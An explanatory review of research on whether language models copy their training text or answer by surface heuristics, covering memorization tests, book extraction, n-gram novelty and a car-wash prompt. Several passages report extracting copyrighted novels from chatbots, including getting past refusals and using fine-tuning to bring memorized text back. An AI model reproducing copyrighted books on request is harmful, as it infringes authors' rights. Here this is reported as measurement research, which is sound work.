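# Evidence that language models copy training text and answer by heuristics rather than by what a prompt means

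## The two claims and the background they need

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. Developers train it on very large collections of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Researchers disagree about how much of a model's output is copied from the writing it was trained on, and about whether its answers depend on what a question means.

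Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, gave OLMo-7B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, human-written reviews of the film *The Last Black Man in San Francisco* and asked for a summary. The output described "a poignant, beautifully shot film". The institute publishes OLMo's training text, and the summary does not occur in it, but most of the grammatical patterns that the model repeats do. The researchers labelled each word with its part of speech and found 35 different sequences of five to eight labels that recurred across the model's film summaries. Of these, 33 also occur in the training text. A typical sequence is adjective, noun, conjunction, adjective, noun, which matches a phrase like *sharp writing and strong acting*.

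The other example dates from February 2026, when a social media user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), all four (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reprints sample replies in which Gemini and DeepSeek give the same advice, and one of the replies calls driving such a distance inefficient. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

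The film summary illustrates the copying claim, which is that language models take much of their output, in words or grammatical patterns, from their training text. An experimenter can test this by comparing the output with the training text. The car wash replies illustrate the heuristic claim, which is that surface features of a prompt often decide a model's answer when the prompt's meaning should. A heuristic is a rule that often gives the right answer without the computation the task calls for, such as "if the place is near, walk". To test this claim, an experimenter changes the prompt and checks whether the answer changes as it should.

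Either claim can be true without the other, though people often treat them as one, probably because both attribute a weakness to the statistics of the training text. A chatbot can recommend the walk in sentences that nobody has written before. A user who asks for the first line of *Pride and Prejudice* wants a copy, so a model that outputs the line word for word has done what the prompt meant.

Good output does not settle either question. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (*How much do language models copy from their training data?*, 2021) point out that a model that copies a paragraph from its training text will produce coherent prose without having learned to write coherently. Li and colleagues similarly point out that a model could correctly answer "drive" to the car wash question just by favouring the car whenever someone asks about walking or driving.

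### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2 on the WebText corpus, which has about 1.1 tokens per word because most common words are a single token and rarer ones split into several. By combining parts of words, a model can produce words that are missing from its training text, such as *IKEA-ness* and *Swissified*, which McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-2's output.

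Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model makes this prediction at each position in the training text. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the text so far is "The car wash is close, so you should", and the model gives *walk* a probability of 0.60 and *drive* 0.20. The penalty is 0.51 if the training text continues with *walk* and 1.61 if it continues with *drive*. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty.

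A writer's next word depends on grammar, habit, knowledge of the world and purpose, but next-token prediction collapses all of these into a single score, as Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. Anything that helps predict the next token lowers the penalty, whether it is a stored phrase, a crude association between "close" and "walk", or a representation of where the car has to be. We therefore cannot tell from the training objective alone which of these a model has acquired.

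Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably respond to a question with an answer. Developers then usually apply instruction tuning, further training on examples of instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference training often follows, in which people or another model compare responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. OLMo-7B-Instruct went through all three stages, with a public dataset for each (Dolma, Tulu-V2 and UltraFeedback). Many recent models are also trained to produce intermediate reasoning steps before an answer. So "next-token predictor" fairly describes how a chatbot outputs text and what pretraining optimizes, but it leaves out what the later stages optimize. A result measured on a base model may not hold for the chatbot built from it.

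The prompt is the text that the model receives. In a chatbot, it normally includes the user's message and instructions from the operator that the user does not see. Each new token is added to the input for the next prediction, so an early word choice affects everything after it.

The model gives each possible next token a probability, and a separate rule, the decoding method, picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, usually after reshaping the distribution. Temperature T reshapes it by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the leading tokens, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities together reach p. The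 table applies these rules to an invented distribution with five possible tokens.

| Next token | Model's probability | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| drive | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| just | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.11 |
| take | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| leave | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

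Greedy decoding would output *walk* every time, but sampling from the unmodified distribution would give *drive* in one run out of five. A single reply is therefore weak evidence about a model, so Jo ran each version of the car wash prompt 20 times, and Zimmerman and colleagues collected 50 outputs per model and task.

Any measurement of how much a model copies also depends on the decoding method. McCoy and colleagues compared 12 decoding methods and found that raising k, p or the temperature made the output more novel but lowered its quality by their automatic measure, which they admit is rough. They suggest that the tokens a model ranks highest tend to continue sequences from its training text.

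### Form and meaning

Linguistic form is the observable side of language, such as sounds, marks on a page, or bytes in a file. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between a form and something outside language, namely what the speaker is trying to achieve. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression then means recovering i from e. They distinguish this meaning from conventional meaning, which is what an expression contributes in every context where people use it.

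The car wash question shows the difference. The conventional meaning of "Should I walk or drive?" is a request to choose between two ways of covering a distance. The person asking wants a clean car, so the car has to be there, although the person doesn't mention this. *Intended meaning* here means what the writer of a prompt wants done or answered, including anything left unsaid.

A researcher can measure copying without any theory of meaning, because words, word sequences and part-of-speech sequences are all form. McCoy and colleagues state that their main analyses test for abstractions governing form, not meaning. To test the heuristic claim, however, an experimenter has to decide which answer fits the intended meaning before scoring anything. Li and colleagues had five people judge every version of each scenario in their main test set, and kept only scenarios on which at least four of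 the five agreed.

### Where the dispute came from

In 2020, when BERT and GPT-2 were the prominent models, Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on form cannot in principle learn meaning. The position got its popular name from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". *Stochastic* means governed by chance. The paper more broadly covered the risks of ever larger models, including the biases they absorb from undocumented text.

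The famous description of language models by Bender, Gebru and colleagues contains both claims. The first is that a model stitches together sequences it observed in training, which concerns where its output comes from. The second is that it does so without reference to meaning, which concerns what governs the output. To support the second claim, they cite experiments that removed spurious cues from language-understanding tests. These experiments are evidence that models rely on heuristics, but they don't directly show how much models copy.

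*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) soon replied that "understanding" covers several things. It argued that text is enough for learning the structure of language, but that understanding in the sense of acting in the world also requires motor skills. McCoy and colleagues measured parroting and found evidence on both sides. In the output of Transformer-XL, a model trained on Wikipedia articles, 74% of sentences had a syntactic structure that no training sentence has. However, GPT-2 sometimes duplicated training passages more than 1,000 words long.

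The most recent attempt at a refutation is a September 2026 preprint by Zimmerman and colleagues. They described the rules of invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model and a Qwen model in two settings, without giving examples, and chose rules whose correct output would be statistically unusual. For every rule, at least one model showed clear signs of following it. They offer these results as an existence proof against the strong thesis that token co-occurrence and other surface patterns can explain everything a model does. An existence proof is enough to refute the claim that models cannot respond to what a prompt means, but not the claim that they usually do not. Zimmerman and colleagues also report that surface plausibility still strongly constrains what the models produce. Their results are preliminary and cover only part of the planned set of rules.

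### Open and closed training text

Showing that a model copied a passage requires the training text, which most developers do not publish. Bender, Gebru and colleagues noted in 2021 that GPT-3's training text was not openly available. McCoy and colleagues studied GPT-2 because its training set, WebText, was the largest they could access. WebText contains 7.7 billion words from web pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI did not release it in full, but outside researchers have since built approximate copies using the same method.

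Open corpora removed this obstacle for some models. One is the Pile, an 800GB dataset of diverse text (cited in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, 2025). Another is Dolma, the pretraining text of the early OLMo models, which has three trillion tokens (*Dolma*, 2024) and is about 350 times the size of WebText. Because the data was public, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, could build a tool that traces a model's output to matching passages among trillions of training tokens.

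The larger a model's training corpus, the more likely it is to contain any given short phrase, whether a model or a person wrote the phrase. Raw overlap rates from GPT-2 and OLMo are therefore not comparable, and a rate means little without a human baseline, which is the same measurement made on text written by people. For their baseline, McCoy and colleagues used the text that followed each prompt in the original documents.

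Even when training data is open, some kinds of copying remain hidden. OLMoTrace searches for exact matches, so changing a word breaks the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that after variables in code were renamed, OLMoTrace was ineffective at finding the source of stretches longer than 15 tokens.

Shaib and colleagues call a model closed if its developer withholds the training data. By this definition Llama and Mistral are closed, like GPT-4o, even though anyone can download their weights (the internal numbers set by training). Researchers can only study what closed models copy indirectly, by searching the public web as a stand-in for the training text or by comparing a model's habits with those of an open model. A long verbatim match with a web page is strong evidence of copying, because a passage of several hundred words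 is very unlikely to recur by chance. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence against copying, because the source may be a book or a private dataset that the search did not cover.

Testing the heuristic claim requires less access. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can edit a question and see whether the answer changes, and Li and colleagues did this with closed commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. To measure the exact probabilities of *walk* and *drive* at each distance, they used seven models with downloadable weights. Researchers need the training text only to explain where a heuristic came from. As a result, the most direct measurements of copying come from comparatively small models such as GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, while tests for heuristics extend to much more capable ones.

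## Word-for-word copying: memorization, extraction and unprompted reproduction

Llama 1 13B, a base model that Meta released in 2023, was trained on a collection of books that includes *The Great Gatsby*. A passage late in the novel begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that if the prompt contains the start of this passage, the model produces the next 50 tokens word for word about one time in seven. Someone who uses the model to continue a packing list or a weather report will almost certainly never see the passage.

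The model has memorized this passage, which means that its weights hold the text in some form and that someone can get a near-exact copy out of them. The researchers extracted the passage by deliberately prompting the model to output the memorized text. Unprompted reproduction would instead happen if a user wanted a few original lines about selfish rich people and the model output Fitzgerald's.

Extracting a long, distinctive passage that was not in the prompt is strong evidence of memorization, because the model has no other source for it. A failed attempt is only weak evidence against memorization, since another prompt might have worked. Neither result shows how often the model produces the passage in normal use.

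### The standard test

Researchers usually test for memorization in four steps:

1. Take 100 consecutive tokens from a document in the training text.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix.
3. Let the model generate 50 more tokens by greedy decoding.
4. Compare the output with the 50 tokens that follow the prefix in the document, called the target suffix. The passage counts as extracted only if every token matches.

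Fifty tokens are about 37 English words. The test needs a long suffix because short matches happen by chance. If a model continues "once upon" with "a time", that isn't evidence that it memorized any particular document. The test works best on base models, since a chatbot that receives half a paragraph of a novel tends to reply to it rather than continue it.

The *Gatsby* passage shows that this test can miss text a model has a substantial chance of reproducing exactly. When Llama 1 13B continues the passage by greedy decoding, its output matches the book except at the very end, where it has an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so the standard test records a failure. Yet the model gives Fitzgerald's exact words almost the same probability (0.1431) as the version with the ellipsis (0.1477).

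### From a yes or no to a probability

Hayes and colleagues proposed a version of the test that avoids this problem by computing how likely the model is to produce the target suffix. If the prefix is tokens 1 to 50 and the suffix is tokens 51 to 100, this probability is a product of 50 factors:

p = P(t₅₁ | t₁, …, t₅₀) × P(t₅₂ | t₁, …, t₅₁) × … × P(t₁₀₀ | t₁, …, t₉₉)

The researchers compute p without generating any text. They feed all 100 tokens into the model at once, read off the probability it gives each suffix token, adjust these probabilities for the decoding method, and multiply them together.

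A product of 50 numbers below one is normally tiny. Even if the model gave every token in the suffix a probability of 90%, p would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a suffix of 100 tokens, it would be 0.0027%. In ordinary prose, many words could come next at most points, so a model that has not memorized a passage gives it a far lower probability than this.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, counted a passage as extracted if the model's probability of generating it word for word was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it looks because, over 50 tokens, it requires an average probability of about 87% per token (the geometric mean). Even if the model were certain of 47 tokens, the other three could not all fall below 10%.

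If someone tries the same prefix n times, the chance of seeing the exact suffix at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the *Gatsby* passage, p is 0.1431, so the chance of extracting it at least once is 66% in seven attempts and 95% in 20. A passage right at the 0.1% threshold takes about 3,000 attempts to reach 95%. In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues compare a passage with a probability of 0.5, which should appear once in about two attempts, with one at 0.002, which should appear once in about 500. The standard test, which uses greedy decoding, doesn't measure this difference and could count both as extracted.

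The threshold is only useful if text the model has never seen stays below it. To check this, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, including the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, after the training text for Llama 3.1 had been collected in 2024. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had a probability close to 0.1%. With the longer prefixes, the highest probability among roughly 62,000 passages was about one in 10 quadrillion.

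They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training text did not include whole copyrighted books, on a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Only famous quotations within the essays passed, such as lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 very likely learned these from other documents. A successful extraction therefore shows that a model memorized the words, but not always which document it learned them from.

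### How much of a book a model memorizes

Earlier studies mostly reported average memorization across passages drawn at random from the training text. Cooper and colleagues instead measured how much of a particular book a particular model had memorized. They tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They drew half of the 200 at random, and the rest included popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

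For each book, they started a new 100-token passage every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They computed each book's coverage, the share of its characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability reaches a chosen threshold.

Most models had memorized little of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized more than any other model in the study, coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2%. But it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table compares coverage of the first Harry Potter novel and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

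| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | At p ≥ 10% | At p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

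The last column means that 43% of *Harry Potter* lies in passages that Llama 3.1 70B completes word for word at least half the time. You couldn't see this from an average, because the model's extraction rate across random passages from Books3 is only about 0.6%.

The test supplies 50 tokens of the real text for every 50 it checks, so high coverage does not by itself show that anyone could get the whole book out of the model. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter and let it continue from its own output. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the entire novel.

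### Counting near-exact copies

An exact match is a strict requirement, as the ellipsis in the *Gatsby* example shows. In their 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues also counted versions of the suffix that differ from the original by at most five edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The relevant probability is then the sum of the probabilities of all such versions.

No one can compute this sum directly, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are over a trillion ways to replace one or two tokens in a 50-token suffix. The researchers instead used beam search, which extends several continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. Adding up the probabilities of the near-exact copies it finds gives a minimum for the true sum. For the *Gatsby* passage this minimum is 0.716, so Llama 1 13B outputs the passage exactly or with trivial changes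 at least seven times in ten. It outputs the exact wording one time in seven.

The choice of test also strongly affects overall rates. The researchers applied four tests to passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in the training text of OLMo 2 32B. The standard test extracted 0.61% of the passages. Allowing five edits raised this to 1.62%, and using probabilities with exact matching gave 1.42%. Making both changes gave 2.57%, about four times the standard figure. Rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text written after the model's training, so the looser test does not seem to be picking up chance matches.

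Many of the edits are minor differences in spelling, spacing or punctuation, perhaps because the training text contained several editions of the same book. Counting passages with such edits as copies seems reasonable when measuring what a model has memorized, but then a memorization rate is hard to interpret unless we know which test produced it.

### Books from commercial chatbots

The models behind commercial chatbots are harder to test because their developers train them to converse and to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and because outside researchers usually cannot see the token probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model a short passage from the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro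 and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get around this.

To score the output, they looked for near-exact blocks of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book, and divided the total number of matching words by the length of the book. For the first Harry Potter novel, the best runs gave:

| Model | Share of the novel extracted | Refusals to overcome |
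|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

None of the four developers publishes its training text, so Ahmed and colleagues inferred that it included the book from the length of the matches. The inference seems sound, because the prompts contained nothing from the book apart from the short opening, and some matching blocks ran to thousands of words.

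The scores can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorized. Each score comes from the single run that extracted the most text, and the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% mostly reflects when it began refusing, and it may have memorized much more.

*Harry Potter* is also not a typical book. The researchers tried 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized. Even so, most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet output nearly all of four books, two of which are out of copyright in the United States. The experiment shows that a commercial chatbot can contain an entire novel, but it does not estimate how many novels a chatbot contains.

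Ahmed and colleagues report that two US courts found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, with limits. They also report that a German court ruled that memorized text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, though that ruling was under appeal when they wrote.

### The dispute over fine-tuned models

If refusals only hide memorized text, further training might bring it back. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* by fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 (training them further on a small, specialized dataset) to expand plot summaries into full passages of an author's prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and collected 100 outputs for each passage.

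Their main measure is the share of a book's words that fall within a match of at least five consecutive words in any of these outputs, excluding phrases already in the summary. For the most affected books, this share reached 85–90%. The longest single match exceeded 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36% on the same measure and never matched more than 26 words in a row. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, which they cannot have learned during fine-tuning.

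In September 2026, Cooper argued in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the 85–90% figure is invalid. Cooper, a co-author of the book-extraction studies described above, accepts that the matches of several hundred words are genuine but objects to the minimum match length of five words, far below the usual 37 or so. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in many books. With 100 outputs for every passage, each model also generates about 100 times as much text as the book contains, which makes chance matches more likely.

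Cooper also argues that the summaries may leak the answer, because they give the characters and the events in order, often in the book's own words. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a walk down to the marsh, a capable model might write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having seen the sentence. The researchers would count that sentence as memorized, because they remove a match only where five consecutive words of it also occur in the summary.

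One comparison in the original study supports the objection. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories, its score for *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest match stayed at 18 words. Running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training could settle the matter, but Cooper points out that the study has no such control.

Cooper also complained that the paper left out the lengths of the matches. The paper now includes a breakdown by length, which is more informative than the headline figure.

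When the models were fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors, matches covered 48.54% of a book on average. Matches of five to nine words made up 76.6% of that coverage. Matches of 50 words or more made up only 5.6% of it, or roughly 3% of an average book. Some books had a much higher share, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where these long matches alone covered 68.9% of the book in GPT-4o's output.

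Liu and colleagues also estimate how high the score can go by chance. Outputs written for one book cover 11.10% of an unrelated book on average, well below the main results. But this check does not address leakage, because the model had not received a summary of the unrelated book. The long matches therefore show that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text, and a great deal of it for a few books, but the 85–90% figure does not reliably measure how much of a book a model memorized.

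### Copying that nobody asked for

All of these experiments tried to make models copy text. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how often models copy when users ask for something else. They gave 3,696 everyday writing prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Rwanda, to 2024 versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini. The models' training texts are undisclosed, so they searched for matches in 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. Their rates are minimums because the search missed any copied text that wasn't in that collection.

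Aerni and colleagues counted a string as reproduced if at least 50 consecutive characters appeared in the web text, excluding anything already in the prompt. This threshold is much lower than the extraction test's 50 tokens, which come to 150–200 characters. The phrase "it is important to note that there are a number of" is exactly 50 characters long, so it meets the threshold, though using it isn't plagiarism. They acknowledge that their matches include both stock phrases and rare memorized strings.

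By this measure, between 7% (Gemini) and just over 15% (Claude 3 Opus) of the models' text already existed online. Explanatory writing produced at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia-style prompts averaged over 27%. Tens of thousands of real chatbot conversations, most of them with older models, showed similar rates.

As a human baseline, the researchers used stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training. The median human text contained no 50-character match, while the median for the models was as high as 7.5%. Human film reviews had a mean above 7%, but the researchers trace this to a few reviewers who had plagiarized.

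Part of the gap may come from a blander style. To separate style from memorization, the researchers asked each model to write news articles about real events from before and after its training. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that memorized text contributes a good deal.

Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. In the worst cases, nearly all of an answer existed online, often in pieces from several sources. The longest match came from a request for a tutorial on setting up an Nginx web server. Prompts that encouraged creativity lowered the average overlap but did not prevent occasional very long copies.

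### What makes copying more likely

Researchers do not fully understand why a model memorizes one passage and not another, but repetition in the training text is one clear factor. Phi 4 could complete the Bible verses in Coates's essays but not the essays themselves. Popular books are quoted, excerpted and pirated more often than others, and Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and its score on their measure. This result is consistent with repetition making memorization more likely, but a correlation cannot show that repetition is the cause, and the measure has the weaknesses described above.

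Model size also affects how much text can be extracted. Cooper and colleagues could extract 240 passages of *The Great Gatsby* from the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, 535 from the one with 13 billion and 4,324 from the one with 70 billion. The trend does not hold for every book. At the 50% threshold, coverage of *Sandman Slim* is slightly higher for Pythia 12B than for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, although both figures are tiny.

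Because of these factors, a memorized book is weak evidence about how a model typically answers. *Harry Potter* is among the most copied novels in the world, and researchers recovered it by supplying its opening words and asking for more. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter supplies no such opening, and few documents in the training text are repeated as often. Long copies do occur without such a request, and GPT-2 sometimes duplicated passages of over 1,000 words, but most matches are short.

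A refusal also doesn't show that a model can't reproduce a text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused to continue *Harry Potter* when the researchers first asked, but it could output nearly the whole book.

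## How new the word sequences are

A model that never reproduces a long passage could still build its sentences from three- or four-word phrases in its training text. To measure this, researchers split the output into n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. The *n-gram novelty* of a text is the share of its n-grams, for a given n, that do not occur in the training text.

### A worked example

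Suppose a model's entire training text consists of two sentences:

- *the old dog slept by the door*
- *the cat slept on the warm rug*

The model then outputs *the old cat slept by the warm door*. Every word occurs in the training text, so single-word novelty is zero. Two of the seven bigrams (sequences of two words) are new, *old cat* and *warm door*, so bigram novelty is 2/7, or 29%. Of the six trigrams, only *slept by the* occurs in the training text, so trigram novelty is 5/6, or 83%. All five 4-grams are new.

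Novelty never falls as n grows, because any sequence that contains a new sequence is itself new. We therefore can't interpret a novelty figure unless we know n. To get a single number, McCoy and colleagues introduced the *pointwise duplication score*, which gives each word the length of the shortest new n-gram that ends at that word.

| Word | Longest sequence ending here that occurs in training | Shortest new sequence ending here | Score |
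|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | old cat | 2 |
| slept | cat slept | old cat slept | 3 |
| by | slept by | cat slept by | 3 |
| the | slept by the | cat slept by the | 4 |
| warm | the warm | by the warm | 3 |
| door | door | warm door | 2 |

The average score is 17/6, or about 2.8. A higher average means more duplication. The first two words, *the old*, have no score because no new sequence ends at them. In the real experiments, a prompt supplies earlier words. One very long copy can dominate the average, so McCoy and colleagues also report a version that caps each word's score at 5.

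More novelty is not always better. Shuffling the output into *door the by warm cat old slept the* makes all seven bigrams new but produces nonsense, and people have good reason to repeat things like book titles. A novelty figure therefore needs some check on quality as well as a human baseline.

### The first measurements

McCoy and colleagues (2021, journal version 2023) applied their set of tests, RAVEN, to GPT-2 and to three models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. The three were an LSTM, an older design that works through a text word by word; a Transformer, the design behind current language models; and Transformer-XL, which combines features of both.

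Each Wikipedia model received 1,000 prompts of 512 words from articles outside its training text, and continued each for 1,000 words. GPT-2 received web text of similar length. The researchers sampled each token from the 40 most probable because the developers of GPT-2 and Transformer-XL had used this setting, presumably for its quality. They counted an n-gram as duplicated if it occurred in the training text or earlier in the same document.

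The models' short sequences were new less often than those in human text. Only 2–3% of the Wikipedia models' bigrams were new, compared with 6% in the human text that followed the same prompts. For trigrams, the figures were 17–22% for the models and 31% for the human text. But nearly all of the models' sequences of more than six words were new, a higher share than in the human text.

The exceptions were occasional copies of 100 words or more, mostly of text repeated in the training set. For example, all three Wikipedia models produced the same 100-word passage about the Boat Race, the annual rowing race between Oxford and Cambridge. The passage occurs 56 times in the training set, which has 159 articles about individual Boat Races.

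Decoding settings that raised novelty also lowered quality, as measured by perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. With top-p sampling at p = 0.95, GPT-2 came close to human text in both novelty and quality. Its perplexity was 93.7, against 89.4 for human text, and its capped duplication score was 4.41, against 4.47. None of the models trained on Wikipedia came close on both measures at any setting, perhaps because they had much less training text.

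McCoy and colleagues also checked by hand the words GPT-2 had made up. About 96% were well formed, compared with 99% of the new words in human text, and 94% fitted the grammar of their sentence. GPT-2 chose correctly between *-s* and *-es* in 72 of 74 new plurals (*SQLes* was one of the mistakes). It was less reliable at using its new words in sentences that made sense. In one output, a 4ml tank holds 10.4ml of liquid.

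### A larger corpus gives the opposite pattern

GPT-2's training text is small by later standards. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) repeated the measurement on eight Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights and were trained on the Pile, a text collection of 334 billion tokens.

Scanning a corpus of this size for each n-gram would take too long, so the researchers built an index using a method from genome research. The index is a network whose paths spell out every sequence in the corpus. To check a text, a program follows one connection per token and records the length of the longest sequence ending at that token that occurs in the corpus. When no connection fits the next token, the program drops tokens from the start of the sequence until one fits.

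In the invented example, the program reaches *cat slept* and finds that *by* never follows it. It drops *cat* and continues with *slept by*. It records the length of each sequence in the table's second column, so each length is one less than the duplication score. This method finds matches of any length, and the search time depends on the length of the text being checked, not the size of the corpus.

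Merrill and colleagues compared Pythia 12B with Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile was collected:

| Sequence length | New in Pythia 12B's output | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model was slightly more novel than people for sequences of up to four tokens, and less novel for longer ones. This is the reverse of RAVEN's result at both ends. (A figure caption in the preprint states the pattern backwards, but the numbers, the main text and the published abstract agree.)

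For long sequences, the difference probably comes from the human baseline. Merrill and colleagues first tried text that the Pile's creators had held out from training, which is the kind of baseline RAVEN used. A quarter of these documents shared a sequence of 50 tokens with the training text, and 2.4% appeared there in full, up to the test's 1,000-token limit. Chance cannot explain so many matches of this length, so the Pile must contain duplicates that ended up on both sides of the split. Against this baseline, Pythia's text also looks more novel than the human text. RAVEN's human text had the same problem, since it contained passages of 100 words or more from the training text.

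For short sequences, Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger models and corpus may explain the difference. But in their results, larger models produce less novel text, so model size would have the opposite effect. The decoding method seems a more likely explanation. Their main comparison samples from all possible tokens, including very improbable ones that produce odd new bigrams, while RAVEN used only the top 40. When Merrill and colleagues restricted the sampling, Pythia's novelty fell below that of the newer human text for short sequences as well. Neither paper tests this explanation directly, but it fits both sets of results.

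The next table shows how much the settings matter. It gives the average and the maximum length of the matches that the index found.

| Text | Average match, in tokens | Longest match |
|---|---|---|
| Human text written after the Pile | 4.74 | 66 |
| Pythia 70M | 4.18 | 187 |
| Pythia 12B | 6.19 | 376 |
| Pythia 12B, temperature 1.1 | 4.34 | 375 |
| Pythia 12B, top-k with k = 20 | 11.34 | 507 |
| Pythia 12B, temperature 0.5 | 14.22 | 983 |

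A few very long copies can raise these averages a lot, but the share of new 10-grams also falls. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71% of 10-grams are absent from the training text, compared with about 98% in human text.

Many of the copied sequences are boilerplate, such as a 64-token passage from a software licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. To test the effect of frequency more generally, Merrill and colleagues measured how well Pythia 12B predicts the last token of a sequence. For sequences longer than ten tokens, its prediction loss was about half as large if the whole sequence occurred in the training text, and the loss fell further as the sequence became more frequent. This may be partly because common sequences are easier to predict anyway, though the researchers doubt that this matters much.

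### Two measures that disagree

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) asked how much of a text someone could reassemble from snippets on the web. They counted words instead of n-grams. For a chosen length L, a word is unique if it is not part of any sequence of L or more words that also appears in the reference text.

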